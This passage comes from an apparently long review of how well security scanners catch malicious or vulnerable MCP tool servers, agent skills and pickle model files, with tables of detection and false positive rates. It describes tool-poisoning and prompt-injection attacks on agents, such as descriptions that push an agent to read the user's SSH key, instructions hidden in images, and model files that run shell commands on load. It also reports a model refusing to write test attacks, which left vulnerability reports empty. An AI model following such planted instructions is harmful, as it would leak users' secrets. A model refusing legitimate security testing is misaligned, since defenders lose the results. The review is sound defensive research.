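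Licence terms could be another obstacle. Some software licences, most famously those for databases, forbid customers to publish benchmark results. It's unclear how many AI scanner licences do the same. Palit and Woods mention no such clause and blame providers who didn't respond. They suggest that a body such as MITRE, which already evaluates other security products, might persuade more companies to take part.

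Buyers can find plenty of rankings. *5 Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities* puts Confident AI first, and its author, Ip, is a co-founder of the company. He cites the more than 50 kinds of vulnerability the product looks for, but that number doesn't show how often it is right. Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* lists Synack's own service first.

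*Top LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, on the site Best AI Security Tools, gives detection and false positive rates for eight products, but it doesn't name the testers and the figures are hard to believe. All eight products reportedly faced the same collection of attacks, and garak is credited with detecting 71% of the prompt injections. But garak sends attacks rather than receiving them as a filter does, so this test doesn't make sense for it. The site also attributes Calypso to Robust Intelligence and Vigil to ProtectAI, while Palit and Woods list Calypso and Robust Intelligence separately and name DeadbitsAI as Vigil's developer. The site reports a false positive rate of 5.9% for the filter Rebuff, while Palit and Woods measured 68% on their own prompts. Without the site's data, nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the choice of prompts.

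## Tests of scanners for agent tool servers

Researchers have tested tool-server scanners on malicious servers they wrote, genuine servers they tampered with, and servers with known flaws. The problems a scanner missed depended largely on which parts of a server it examined. Some scanners read only the tool descriptions that a server gives to agents. These can contain hidden instructions, but they don't show what the tools actually do. Other scanners read the source code, or run the server and monitor its behavior. AppSec Santa's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, which ran two scanners on 33 servers, therefore presents its results as a comparison of coverage, not an accuracy ranking.

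The tests also look for two kinds of server, malicious and vulnerable. A malicious server does harm because its developer, or someone who tampered with it, intended it to. A vulnerable server has an unintended flaw, such as a tool that puts a file name straight into a shell command, and an attacker can exploit the flaw through the agent.

### Two scanners on 120 malicious servers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, tested mcp-scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. AI-Infra-Guard used the language model GPT-4o to read source code and configuration files, while mcp-scan examined tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools. For a detection to count, AI-Infra-Guard had to identify the attack itself, but mcp-scan could instead give an explicit warning that the server or a tool was dangerous.

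Besides tools, a server can offer resources (data for the agent to read) and prompts (templates for the user). An attacker can corrupt the description, the code or the output of each. The table shows how many servers out of ten each scanner detected:

| Corrupted part | mcp-scan | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Server name and other metadata | 0 | 0 |
| Launch and connection settings | 0 | 8 |
| Start-up code | 0 | 10 |
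| Tool descriptions | 4 | 4 |
| Tool code | 0 | 7 |
| Tool output | 0 | 2 |
| Resource descriptions | 0 | 0 |
| Resource code | 0 | 10 |
| Resource output | 0 | 7 |
| Prompt descriptions | 0 | 5 |
| Prompt code | 0 | 10 |

For the remaining kind of attack, corrupted prompt output, mcp-scan again found nothing, and Zhao and colleagues list AI-Infra-Guard's result among its weak ones.

mcp-scan found only four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions, and it missed six others of the same kind. AI-Infra-Guard found 37 of the 40 servers with malicious code but only 9 of the 40 with misleading metadata or descriptions. Much of that text sits in the source code and configuration files that AI-Infra-Guard reads, so access to the text wasn't enough. The language model also had to recognise it as deceptive.

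Both scanners missed every server with corrupted server metadata or resource descriptions. One metadata attack uses the name "official-paypal-server" to impersonate PayPal's real server. The name itself is harmless, so a scanner would need information about who is entitled to use it. In separate trials with a demonstration server for each kind of attack, corrupted server metadata succeeded 94% of the time and corrupted resource descriptions 67%.

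Zhao and colleagues generated the ten servers in each row by combining parts from small pools, which included only five malicious prompts for three kinds of attack, so the ten servers are not independent attacks. AI-Infra-Guard's perfect score on prompt code may therefore mean it recognised one or two attacks several times. The test included no harmless servers, so it gives no false positive rate.

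AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50 per server, and its results varied between runs. mcp-scan missed all ten servers with malicious start-up code, and it runs that code during the scan because it launches local servers to scan them. Weibo Zhao, one of the researchers, argues in Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* that detection needs a broader approach because malicious behaviour can appear in several parts of a server. The results date from 2025, before Agent Scan replaced mcp-scan.

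### What tool descriptions leave out

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested Cisco's MCP Scanner, which is unrelated to the similarly named mcp-scan. They made 82 tampered versions of genuine servers and had an agent use tampered and untampered servers for various tasks, with each run counted as a session. The scanner matched each session's tool descriptions and input formats against ten sets of text rules, with its language-model analyzer switched off.

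It flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the others. In numbers of sessions, that is:

| | Attack took effect | Other sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 116 | 186 | 302 |
| Not flagged | 615 | 954 | 1,569 |
| Total | 731 | 1,140 | 1,871 |

An attack took effect in 38.4% of flagged sessions and 39.2% of unflagged ones, compared with 39.1% of all sessions. The flags therefore identified malicious sessions about as well as random flagging would have.

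The main reason is that 52 of the 82 tampered versions changed only the server's behaviour, for example by reading a credentials file during an otherwise normal tool call. Their tool lists were byte-for-byte identical to those of the original servers. Fixed rules always give the same verdict on the same text, so the scanner could not flag one of these tampered servers without also flagging the original, and adding more text rules would not change that.

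The wording also caused misses. One of Cisco's rules searches for phrases such as "tool will not work unless", which appear in published attacks. King and colleagues expressed the same kind of pressure in other words. One of their descriptions said that, for compliance, the agent must read the user's private SSH key before reading anything else. (An SSH key lets its holder log in to other computers.)

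The 16.3% is based on the 1,140 other sessions, which include some in which the server was tampered with but the attack never took effect, so it is not quite a false positive rate for clean servers. If the scanner flagged the poisoned description in such a session, it was right about the server, but the study counted a false positive. Many sessions also used the same server, so the results are less precise than 1,871 independent cases would be.

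Even a perfect tool-server scanner would not have helped in about half of the full collection of 4,047 sessions, because the attack came through a file, a web page, the user's own request or another route that didn't involve an MCP server.

### Source code and later use

Source code shows what the descriptions leave out, but a suspicious line isn't always a weakness. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often this matters. He wrote a scanner that searches source code for 31 text patterns and ran it on 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. It produced 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers. He then checked 294 of them by hand, 42 from each of seven classes:

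| Class of weakness | Correct findings (of 42) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 0.93 |
| Caller's credential passed to another service | 33 | 0.79 |
| Network access without authentication | 30 | 0.71 |
| Outbound requests to unchecked addresses | 30 | 0.71 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 0.24 |
| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 |

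Precision was highest for weaknesses that a short piece of text is nearly enough to establish, such as a dependency listed without a fixed version. For command injection, a pattern can find a line that builds a shell command, but the line is dangerous only if an attacker's text can reach it. That depends on how the rest of the program uses the value, which the scanner doesn't follow.

These differences change which problems look common. Correcting for false positives cuts the share of servers with reported command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, while the share with unauthenticated network access falls only from 9.57% to 6.83%. Kraishan suggests that developers automatically block software releases based on findings in the high-precision classes, and trace the flow of data for findings in the low-precision classes before a person reviews them.

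Across all seven classes, 165 of the 294 findings were correct, a precision of 0.56. This average weights every class equally, although the scanner reported some far more often than others. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged for it raises the precision to about 0.68, mainly because network access without authentication was so common. For command injection alone, five in six flags were wrong.

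Kraishan did all the labelling himself. He followed written rules, mixed the classes together so that his standards wouldn't drift from one to the next, and counted undecidable cases as false positives. That last rule probably makes the precision figures somewhat low. With only one rater, there is no way to tell how often another person would have disagreed.

Kraishan also looked for missed weaknesses by reading 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Two of them (1.7%, 95% confidence interval 0.5% to 5.9%) contained a real problem, in both cases a credential passed to another service.

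The scan covered 248,817 files, so if the 120 unflagged files checked were typical, about 4,100 unflagged files contain a real problem. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,000. Probably only about 2,600 to 3,200 of the scanner's 4,719 findings are correct, so it may have missed more problems than it found.

Kraishan also reports recall of 0.94 to 1.00 within the labelled sample, depending on the class. For forwarded credentials, the scanner found 33 cases and missed 2. He selected 42 flagged cases of this class but only 120 of the many thousands of unflagged files, so the sample contains far fewer misses than the registry does. He acknowledges that the sample can't show the scanner's recall across the whole registry.

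The scanner's eighth class was for tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, and the scanner found none. Kraishan concludes that obvious attacks of this kind are very rare in the registry, with an upper bound of 0.03% of servers. That bound may be too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Nobody tested whether its patterns would recognise reworded attacks, which Cisco's rules missed.

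A scan of the source code can also go out of date quickly. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses at some point. Among them, 370 kept the same name but moved their address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a scan of the earlier version does not cover the new host.

### Running the server

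In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested two existing scanners alongside their own. They used 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two security experts had audited and judged benign. The vulnerabilities let an attacker's input reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file.

Cisco's MCP Scanner judged the servers mainly from their tool descriptions, this time with a language model switched on. MCPSafetyScanner used language-model agents to probe each running server. VIPER-MCP traced dangerous paths through the source code, then ran the server and tried to get an agent to send a harmful value along one of those paths. All three used GPT-5.4.

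| Scanner | Vulnerable servers found (of 130) | Benign servers flagged (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 35 | 32 |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged more benign servers than vulnerable ones. Cisco's scanner flagged slightly more vulnerable servers than benign ones, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. As in the test by King and colleagues, a flag from either tool was almost no help in telling whether a server was vulnerable.

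According to Sun and colleagues, MCPSafetyScanner often treated ordinary access to files or processes as a sign of compromise, while Cisco's scanner labelled tools unsafe because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions. Such mistakes produce many false alarms in a registry of mostly harmless servers. Sun and colleagues had earlier used VIPER-MCP to find 106 new vulnerabilities in 39,884 server repositories. At the same false positive rate, Cisco's scanner would wrongly flag about 9,800 of those repositories.

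Cisco's scanner missed vulnerabilities because most of them were in code that it didn't examine. One was in bytebot, a program that lets an agent control a computer. Its file-writing tool puts the file path into a shell command that runs with administrator rights, so a specially written path can add a second command. The tool's description doesn't reveal this. MCPSafetyScanner ran the servers but, without the code to guide it, often failed to send requests that reached the flaws.

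Sun and colleagues compared their own tool, VIPER-MCP, with two competitors. The collection favoured VIPER-MCP, which had originally discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. They report that its ten misses involved types of flaw it doesn't look for, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers. It found 53 of those, or 84%, compared with 92% of the whole set, which is still far better than either competitor's result.

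The false positive figures are also uncertain. The experts had checked the benign servers only for the types of flaw in the study, so if Cisco's scanner flagged a different but real problem, Sun and colleagues would have counted it as an error. They also changed MCPSafetyScanner's instructions to make it give a yes-or-no verdict instead of its usual written report, which may have affected its results. VIPER-MCP had no false positives, which is plausible because it reports a flaw only after an attack has reached the dangerous operation. However, 130 servers are too few to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 3%.

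VIPER-MCP's recall also depended on the language model it used. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the attacks, it found 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, it found at most two, because the model refused to write attacks. A user who switched to a more cautious model could get reports showing no vulnerabilities for nearly all the vulnerable servers.

Scanners can use behaviour to detect malicious servers as well as vulnerable ones. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Connor, which works out what each tool is supposed to do and checks whether it does anything else when it runs. They report an F1 score of 94.6% on their own dataset, well above the scores of existing tools. F1 alone doesn't show how many of Connor's errors were false positives, and nobody appears to have repeated the test independently.

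King and colleagues trained several detectors on records of system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The best detector caught 98.1% of the malicious sessions on tampered servers and flagged 2.6% of the others. It found 602 of the 615 malicious sessions that Cisco's scanner had missed. Unlike Cisco's scanner, it can only judge a session after the agent has used the server, when the harm may already be done.

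The comparison also favours the detector because King and colleagues had trained it on other sessions from the same collection, and they labelled a session malicious only if their monitoring had recorded the attack's effect. The detector's input included some of the same monitoring records. In a harder test, on families of attack left out of its training, it scored 0.922, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained it, the score fell to 0.759, so it had relied partly on details that may be specific to their laboratory.

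King and colleagues also tested Falco, a monitoring program that applies fixed rules to system calls. It flagged every session, malicious or not. Falco's default rules treat starting a shell, reading certain system files and writing hidden temporary files as suspicious, but Claude Code, the agent in these tests, does all of these things in ordinary use.

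## Labelled tests of scanners for agent skills

Two research groups ran Cisco's Skill Scanner on labelled agent skills and got nearly opposite results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) found that the scanner caught most malicious skills but also flagged more than half of the benign ones. *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) found that it flagged hardly any skills.

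| | Truong-Le and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 73 of 80 (91%) | 21 of 839 (2.5%) |
| Benign skills flagged | 33 of 60 (55%) | 6 of 545 (1.1%) |
| Version of the source code | d943c6 | 48f5934 |
| Files scanned | whole package | main instruction file only |
| What counts as a flag | any alert | an alert of high or critical severity |
| Language-model analyzer | off | off |

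Wang and colleagues' figures come from three collections of skills that they set aside for testing. On their full benchmark of 9,740 skills, the scanner flagged 6.4% of the malicious skills and 0.8% of the benign ones.

Neither result would be much use to a registry with few malicious skills. Suppose 100 skills out of 10,000 are malicious. At the rates in the first column, the scanner would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag 5,445 harmless ones. At the rates in the second column, it would catch two or three and wrongly flag 109. In both cases, about 98% of the flags would be wrong.

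### Why the results for Cisco's scanner differ

Differences between the malicious samples probably explain little of this gap, because both groups drew on the same collection, MalSkillBench. Truong-Le and colleagues took half of their 400 malicious skills from it, and used 320 of the 400 to choose settings and the other 80 for the test. Skill Scanner missed about 23 of the 400, so even if all of those came from MalSkillBench, it flagged at least 88% of the 200 MalSkillBench skills.

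Wang and colleagues' full benchmark contains 7,505 malicious skills, about 3,400 of them from MalSkillBench. Skill Scanner flagged about 480 of the 7,505. Even if all 480 came from MalSkillBench, it would have caught only about 14% of that collection.

The threshold for a flag probably matters more. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, however minor, because that worked best on the skills they used to choose settings. Wang and colleagues counted only high and critical alerts. When they also counted medium ones, the scanner's recall on the full benchmark doubled to 12.7%, and its false positive rate rose to 2.5%. By the same reasoning as before, the scanner still caught at most about 28% of the MalSkillBench skills. The threshold could explain the rest of the gap only if a large share of the skills that Truong-Le and colleagues counted as caught had nothing worse than low-severity alerts.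 That is possible, since the median malicious skill and the median benign skill each had just one alert.

The missing files are another likely cause. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's SKILL.md, the file with the main instructions, so several of Cisco's analyzers, which examine code, had little to examine. If the malicious part of a skill was in a script, the test counted a miss even though the scanner never received that script.

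Labels do not always match the files they describe. Four records had identical instruction files, but their source labelled two malicious and two benign, perhaps because the labels described the test around the skill rather than its text. Wang and colleagues removed 34 instruction files with conflicting labels. They could find a conflict only when the same text also had a benign label, so other harmless-looking files from malicious packages may remain.

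The two groups also used different versions of the scanner, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs with an older pattern-matching library than the scanner requires. Nobody has measured how much either difference affected the results.

The benign skills came from different collections, which could explain part of the difference in false positives. Two thirds of Truong-Le and colleagues' benign skills came from a public list, and nobody had independently checked them, so some of the 33 false positives may be correct detections.

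But settings alone can greatly change a scanner's false positive rate. Wang and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's SkillSpector without its language model, counting only its "do not install" verdicts. It flagged 4 of 2,235 benign skills, or 0.2%. Most of the 2,235 came from the SkillTrustBench benchmark. According to *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026), the SkillTrustBench report gives SkillSpector a false positive rate of 42.4% on likely benign skills from that benchmark.

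The threshold and the missing files are therefore the most likely explanations for most of the gap in Cisco's results. Someone could test this by scanning the complete MalSkillBench packages with one version of the scanner and reporting the results at every severity level.

### SkillFortify and source overlap

SkillFortify, an open scanner that reads skills without running them, also performed very differently in two tests. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, its developer, Bhardwaj (2026), tested it on SkillFortifyBench, a set of 540 program-generated items. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious items (92.6%) and none of the 270 benign ones. In the test by Wang and colleagues, it flagged 25.3% of the malicious skills and 49.9% of the benign ones.

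Both tests counted alerts of medium severity or higher, so the threshold can't explain the difference. The samples can explain much of it. The three collections that Wang and colleagues set aside included 180 skills from SkillFortifyBench itself, and the published rates are enough to separate these from the rest:

| Source of the skills | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortifyBench | 87 of 90 (97%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
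| The other two collections | 125 of 749 (17%) | 272 of 455 (60%) |
| All three | 212 of 839 (25%) | 272 of 545 (50%) |

The scanner did as well on its developer's own skills as the developer had reported. Bhardwaj gives a recall of 96.67% for this type of skill, or 87 out of 90. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results on the other two collections.

On those collections, SkillFortify flagged benign skills more than three times as often as malicious ones. Nearly all the malicious skills came from one collection and all the benign ones from the other, so the scanner may have flagged benign skills more often because of how people wrote the skills in the second collection.

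This is an example of source overlap, where the skills in a test come from the same source as the skills that shaped the scanner. A scanner can benefit from this without memorising individual skills, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that SkillFortify memorised any. A scanner's developer knows certain attacks and certain ways of writing them, and a test built by the same person will tend to contain those attacks written in those ways.

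SkillFortifyBench suited the scanner in another way, because each malicious item contains a single type of attack. Bhardwaj found that pattern matching alone accounted for all 250 detections. A more elaborate analysis, which looks for encoded data combined with an untrusted network address, added no further detections. The scanner missed all eight items that used the name of an organisation's internal package. No pattern in the skill itself could reveal these attacks, because recognising them requires a list of the organisation's package names.

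#### Why generated benign skills are easy

The benign half of SkillFortifyBench consists of simple skills for tasks such as managing files and formatting data. Bhardwaj's program generated them to contain no malicious patterns, so a scanner that looks for such patterns has little to flag.

Real skills are harder to judge because they often do things that malicious skills also do. For example, the benign skill research-lookup tells users to download an installation script and run it immediately, which is part of the vendor's normal installation process. It also reads a secret key from the user's computer and sends it to an outside server, because it needs the key to log in to the service it uses. A scanner that flags every download-and-run command or every transmitted key would wrongly flag this skill, but the same scanner could have no false positives on a set of benign skills without those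 features.

Bhardwaj acknowledges this and calls skills from real installations "the sterner test". The 95% confidence interval for SkillFortify's false positive rate is 0 to 1.4%, but it accounts only for chance variation among skills like the generated ones.

#### The same problem in trained classifiers

Wang and colleagues measured source overlap more directly with classifiers that they trained themselves. The best one learned which words in a skill's instructions tend to go with a malicious label. They tested it in three ways:

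| Skills in the test | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from all sources | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| No malicious skill similar in structure to one in training | 94.6% | 8.7% |
| Only sources absent from training | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Removing similar malicious skills made little difference, so near-copies weren't the main reason for the good result on the random selection. Removing whole sources multiplied the false positives by more than six. The classifier had apparently learned what benign skills from certain sources look like and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious.

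One benign skill, for the website builder Wix, appeared in both the random test and the test with new sources. The classifier labelled it benign when the training data included other skills from its source, but labelled the same text malicious when the data didn't.

The same caution applies to the scanner that Truong-Le and colleagues built. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged only 5 of the 60 benign ones, far fewer than Cisco's scanner. But they developed its rules on skills from the same collections as the test skills. They kept exact duplicates from appearing in both sets, but not close variants, and they didn't test the scanner on a new source.

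### Adding a language model

One might expect Cisco's optional language-model analyzer to reduce false positives, because a language model can consider what a skill is for. When Truong-Le and colleagues switched it on with Qwen3:8B, a small model that they ran on their own machine, the results got worse:

| Cisco's scanner | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Benign flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
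| Without a language model | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| With Qwen3:8B | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Flagging every skill, for comparison | 80 | 60 | 0.73 |

With the small model, the scanner's F1 score was slightly lower than the score for flagging everything.

The comparison changed the threshold for flagging a skill as well as the model. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a flag when the scanner ran without the model, but with the model they used the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, which ignores alerts below high severity. The stricter threshold may explain some of the lost detections. For example, the scanner raised several medium-severity alerts on a malicious skill called emotion-bird but still judged it safe.

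The stricter threshold can't have caused the extra false positives, since on its own it could only have reduced them. Without the model, 27 benign skills had no alerts. At least seven of those must have received an unsafe verdict once the model was on.

These results apply to one small model and don't show how a stronger one would perform in Cisco's scanner. When Mecca and colleagues ran their own scanner, SkillSecurer, with eight models and the same instructions, it identified between 83.6% and 100% of the malicious changes in a set of altered skills, depending on the model.

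#### Evidence from running the skill

The scanner by Truong-Le and colleagues gives its language models more than the text of the skill. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen3:8B, first tries out the skill in an isolated environment for up to five minutes. It skips dangerous steps and records them, while monitoring software logs file changes and network traffic. Other language models then judge the skill from this record, from the results of pattern matching, or from both:

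| Evidence in addition to the skill's content | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Benign flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 21 |
| Pattern matching | 28 | 3 |
| Trial run | 63 | 5 |
| Both | 68 | 5 |

Pattern matching alone made the models flag too few skills. The trial run reduced both false positives and missed findings, but observing behaviour may not account for all of the improvement. The record includes steps that Claude refused to carry out, so the judging models may have benefited from a stronger model's assessment of the skill. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran each skill only once, and the agent might behave differently on another run.

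The research-lookup skill was one of the five remaining false positives. The trial run found no malicious behaviour, and one part of the scanner's report describes the installation command as benign. The scanner still gave the skill a risk score of 92 and labelled it malware.

### Flags for the wrong reason

Most of these tests count a malicious skill as caught if the scanner flags it for any reason, which can make a scanner look much better than it is. Suppose a scanner can't recognise malicious content at all, but flags 55% of all skills because they contain ordinary network commands. Given 80 malicious skills, it would flag about 44, for a recall of 55%.

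If unrelated alerts are equally common in malicious and benign skills, and independent of real detections, then:

reported recall = unrelated flag rate + (1 − unrelated flag rate) × real detection rate

The false positive rate on benign skills gives a rough estimate of the unrelated flag rate. For the scanners that Truong-Le and colleagues tested, the formula gives:

| Scanner | Reported recall | Benign skills flagged | Estimated real detection rate |
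|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco without a language model | 91% | 55% | 81% |
| YARA (a general pattern matcher) | 91% | 82% | 52% |
| Cisco with Qwen3:8B | 85% | 67% | 55% |

Cisco's scanner and YARA have the same reported recall, but unrelated alerts probably account for much more of YARA's. These estimates are rough because malicious and benign skills may differ in length, purpose and amount of code. For example, YARA raised an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one.

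#### Clean and compromised versions of the same skill

Scanning a skill before and after someone adds malicious content gives a fairer comparison. *MMSKILLRISK* (2026) provides 28 clean skills and 36 compromised versions of them. In the compromised versions, the malicious instructions are in images that the agent consults while it works, and the written instructions only direct the agent to those images. The research team ran five scanners on both sets with default settings. They published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of skills:

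| Scanner | Clean flagged (of 28) | Compromised flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 1 (3.6%) | 1 (2.8%) |
| SkillFortify | 2 (7.1%) | 2 (5.6%) |
| ClawGuard Auditor | 4 (14.3%) | 4 (11.1%) |
| GoPlus AgentGuard | 3 (10.7%) | 3 (8.3%) |
| AgentVerus Scanner | 3 (10.7%) | 3 (8.3%) |

Every scanner flagged as many clean skills as compromised ones. The team compared the alerts by hand and found that they were largely the same on both versions of a skill and mostly concerned content already in the clean one. There is little sign that any scanner detected the malicious instructions, even though ClawGuard Auditor's 11.1% would normally count as recall.

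The likely reason is that these scanners mainly examine text and code. They missed malicious instructions outside the material they read, just as Cisco's tool-server scanner missed malicious behaviour that didn't appear in tool descriptions. Agents carried out the malicious action in 43.1% of runs across nine combinations of model and agent software.

The low rates on the clean skills are weaker evidence. The team used only five of the 28 skills as published and adapted or wrote the other 23, so the set may contain fewer suspicious-looking commands than skills from a public marketplace.

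#### Identifying the injected fault

Mecca and colleagues use two measures to separate real detections from lucky ones. The generic detection rate is the share of altered skills the scanner flags for any reason. The injection detection rate is the share in which it identifies the malicious change itself. To calculate the injection detection rate, they record each change and compare it with the passages the scanner quotes in its report. A close match counts as a detection, and a separate language model judges the less obvious cases.

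They used 165 altered skills from a benchmark called Skill-Inject to compare models for SkillSecurer. These are four of the eight results:

| Model | Flagged for any reason | Identified the change | Flagged only for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 165 | 165 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 162 | 159 | 3 |
| Gemma 31B | 160 | 153 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 163 | 142 | 21 |

GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, has a generic rate of 98.8% and an injection detection rate of 86.1%. It failed to identify 23 of the changes, but the generic rate counts 21 of those cases as detections because the model flagged something else in the skill. It also reported 214 problems unrelated to the changes, and a manual review found that most of them were unsupported or invented.

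If a scanner flags a harmless network command in a skill that also contains a malicious instruction, the developer may remove the command or decide that the flag is false, and in either case leave the malicious instruction in place.

Mecca and colleagues then compared SkillSecurer with existing scanners on the same 165 skills and on 180 more that their own software had altered. Every scanner that relies on a language model used the same one. SkillSecurer, running on Claude Sonnet 5, was the only scanner to identify all 345 changes.

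Several parts of the comparison favoured SkillSecurer:

- Mecca and colleagues had chosen Claude Sonnet 5 because it did best in SkillSecurer on the same 165 skills.
- They made the 180 other skills from 20 clean ones in which SkillSecurer had found no problems. Any flag that it raised after the change was therefore likely to concern the change, while the other scanners may already have had complaints about the originals.
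- SkillSecurer's reports quote the suspicious passage in the form that the checking software needs. For scanners without such reports, Mecca and colleagues could only estimate a range for the injection detection rate.

All 345 skills contained a malicious change, so this part of the study gives no false positive rate. Mecca and colleagues tested for false alarms separately by running SkillSecurer on 130 likely benign skills from SkillTrustBench. SkillSecurer flagged 45 of them (34.6%) and reported 87 problems. Three reviewers examined each problem, and at least two of them confirmed it in 74 cases.

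SkillSecurer's false positive rate is 34.6% of benign skills, compared with 42.4% to 84.0% in the SkillTrustBench report. Mecca and colleagues compare the SkillTrustBench rates with the remaining 14.9% instead, which greatly overstates the difference because that figure is a share of reported problems.

The 74 confirmed problems were weaknesses such as excessive permissions and unsafe ways of running code, and none appeared to be deliberate. All 45 flagged skills would be false positives in a test for malicious skills, but many of the same flags would be correct in a test for vulnerable ones.

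## Tests of scanners for model files

Harmless model files, like harmless agent skills, often contain the same operations as malicious ones, mainly because many models still use the pickle format.

### How loading a model can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Most instructions create plain data such as numbers and lists, but one kind imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. Machine-learning libraries need both, for example to call the function that reads a model's weights into memory. Python doesn't check what the function is for, so if the file names one that runs shell commands, loading the model runs whatever command the file supplies.

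A scanner can compare the functions a model file imports with a list of forbidden ones. It then misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list, and Python and its add-on libraries offer many ways to run code. Alternatively, it can flag every function outside a list of permitted ones. That catches unfamiliar attacks, but it also flags harmless models from any library missing from the list.

Some functions don't belong on either list. `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but image-recognition models in the YOLO family also need it to rebuild their components. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a function's name alone can't show whether a model is malicious, because that depends on the function's arguments and on what the file does with the result.

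### The PickleBall test

For *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 336 files to test for both false positives and missed findings. The 252 benign files are Hugging Face models with at least 100 downloads a month, made with 16 libraries. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where two earlier scanners had found them, and the team built the other two to get past existing scanners. Relying on earlier scanners' finds probably inflates measured recall, because the set excludes malicious uploads that both scanners missed.

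Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, later ran more tools on the same files. The table combines the two tests:

| Tool | Method | Malicious caught (of 84) | Benign flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
| picklescan | Mainly a forbidden list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other checks | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Permitted list | 84 | 95 |
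| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |

The weights-only loader and PickleBall refuse to load a file that uses a function outside their lists of allowed functions. They aren't scanners, but the table counts a refusal as a flag.

Kellas and colleagues write that ModelScan had no false positives, but their table gives 16. Ali and Case also found 16, so the table is probably right. They trace these errors to `getattr`, which ModelScan forbids, and report the same 16 for picklescan. ModelAudit's 91 false positives have several causes. For example, it mistook the names of some model parameters for dangerous Python functions.

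ModelTracer and ModelShield had no false positives, but they missed nearly half of the malicious files. ModelTracer reacts to only four kinds of system call, so it misses a model that reads or writes files without starting a program or opening a connection. ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, can only detect an attack that happens during the test. Five of the files it missed needed software that the test machine lacked, and four were attacks on Windows.

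Ali and Case report that Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, caught 2 of the 84 malicious files and flagged all 252 benign ones. They blame crashes and formats it couldn't read. The result is hard to believe, because an unreadable file should get the same verdict whether it is malicious or not. They may have counted a failed scan as a miss when the file was malicious and as a false alarm when it was benign. In another part of their study, Fickling caught about 80% of a different set of malicious models.

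### Malicious files that do no harm

At least one of the 84 malicious labels is wrong. Ali and Case found no attack in one of the labeled files, which contains a sentiment-analysis model, and Qin and colleagues separately reached the same conclusion. PickleBall and the weights-only loader both rejected this file, and the original test counted the rejections as successes.

Another 23 of the "malicious" files ran without doing anything that Ali and Case consider harmful. Sixteen only print text. Four write small files, one of them named YOUAREHACKED.txt. A hub's operators would still reasonably want to know about these models, because somebody put code in them that doesn't belong in a model.

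Counting all 24 files as harmless lowers picklescan's precision on this collection from 83% to about 60% and raises ModelShield's recall from 56% to 78%. When testing a hub's scanner, I would keep the print-only files in the malicious group, because the same technique could deliver a real attack, but report them separately.

### Fickling on 3,000 popular models

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran a much larger test of false positives. The paper is mainly about evasion, and they found that specially made malicious files often got past existing scanners. For the benign set, they used the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face that were available as PyTorch pickle files, leaving out any that the hub's own scanners had flagged. They didn't inspect the files by hand, so the models are only presumed benign, though that is a fair presumption for popular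 models.

Fickling rated nearly all of them "likely unsafe":

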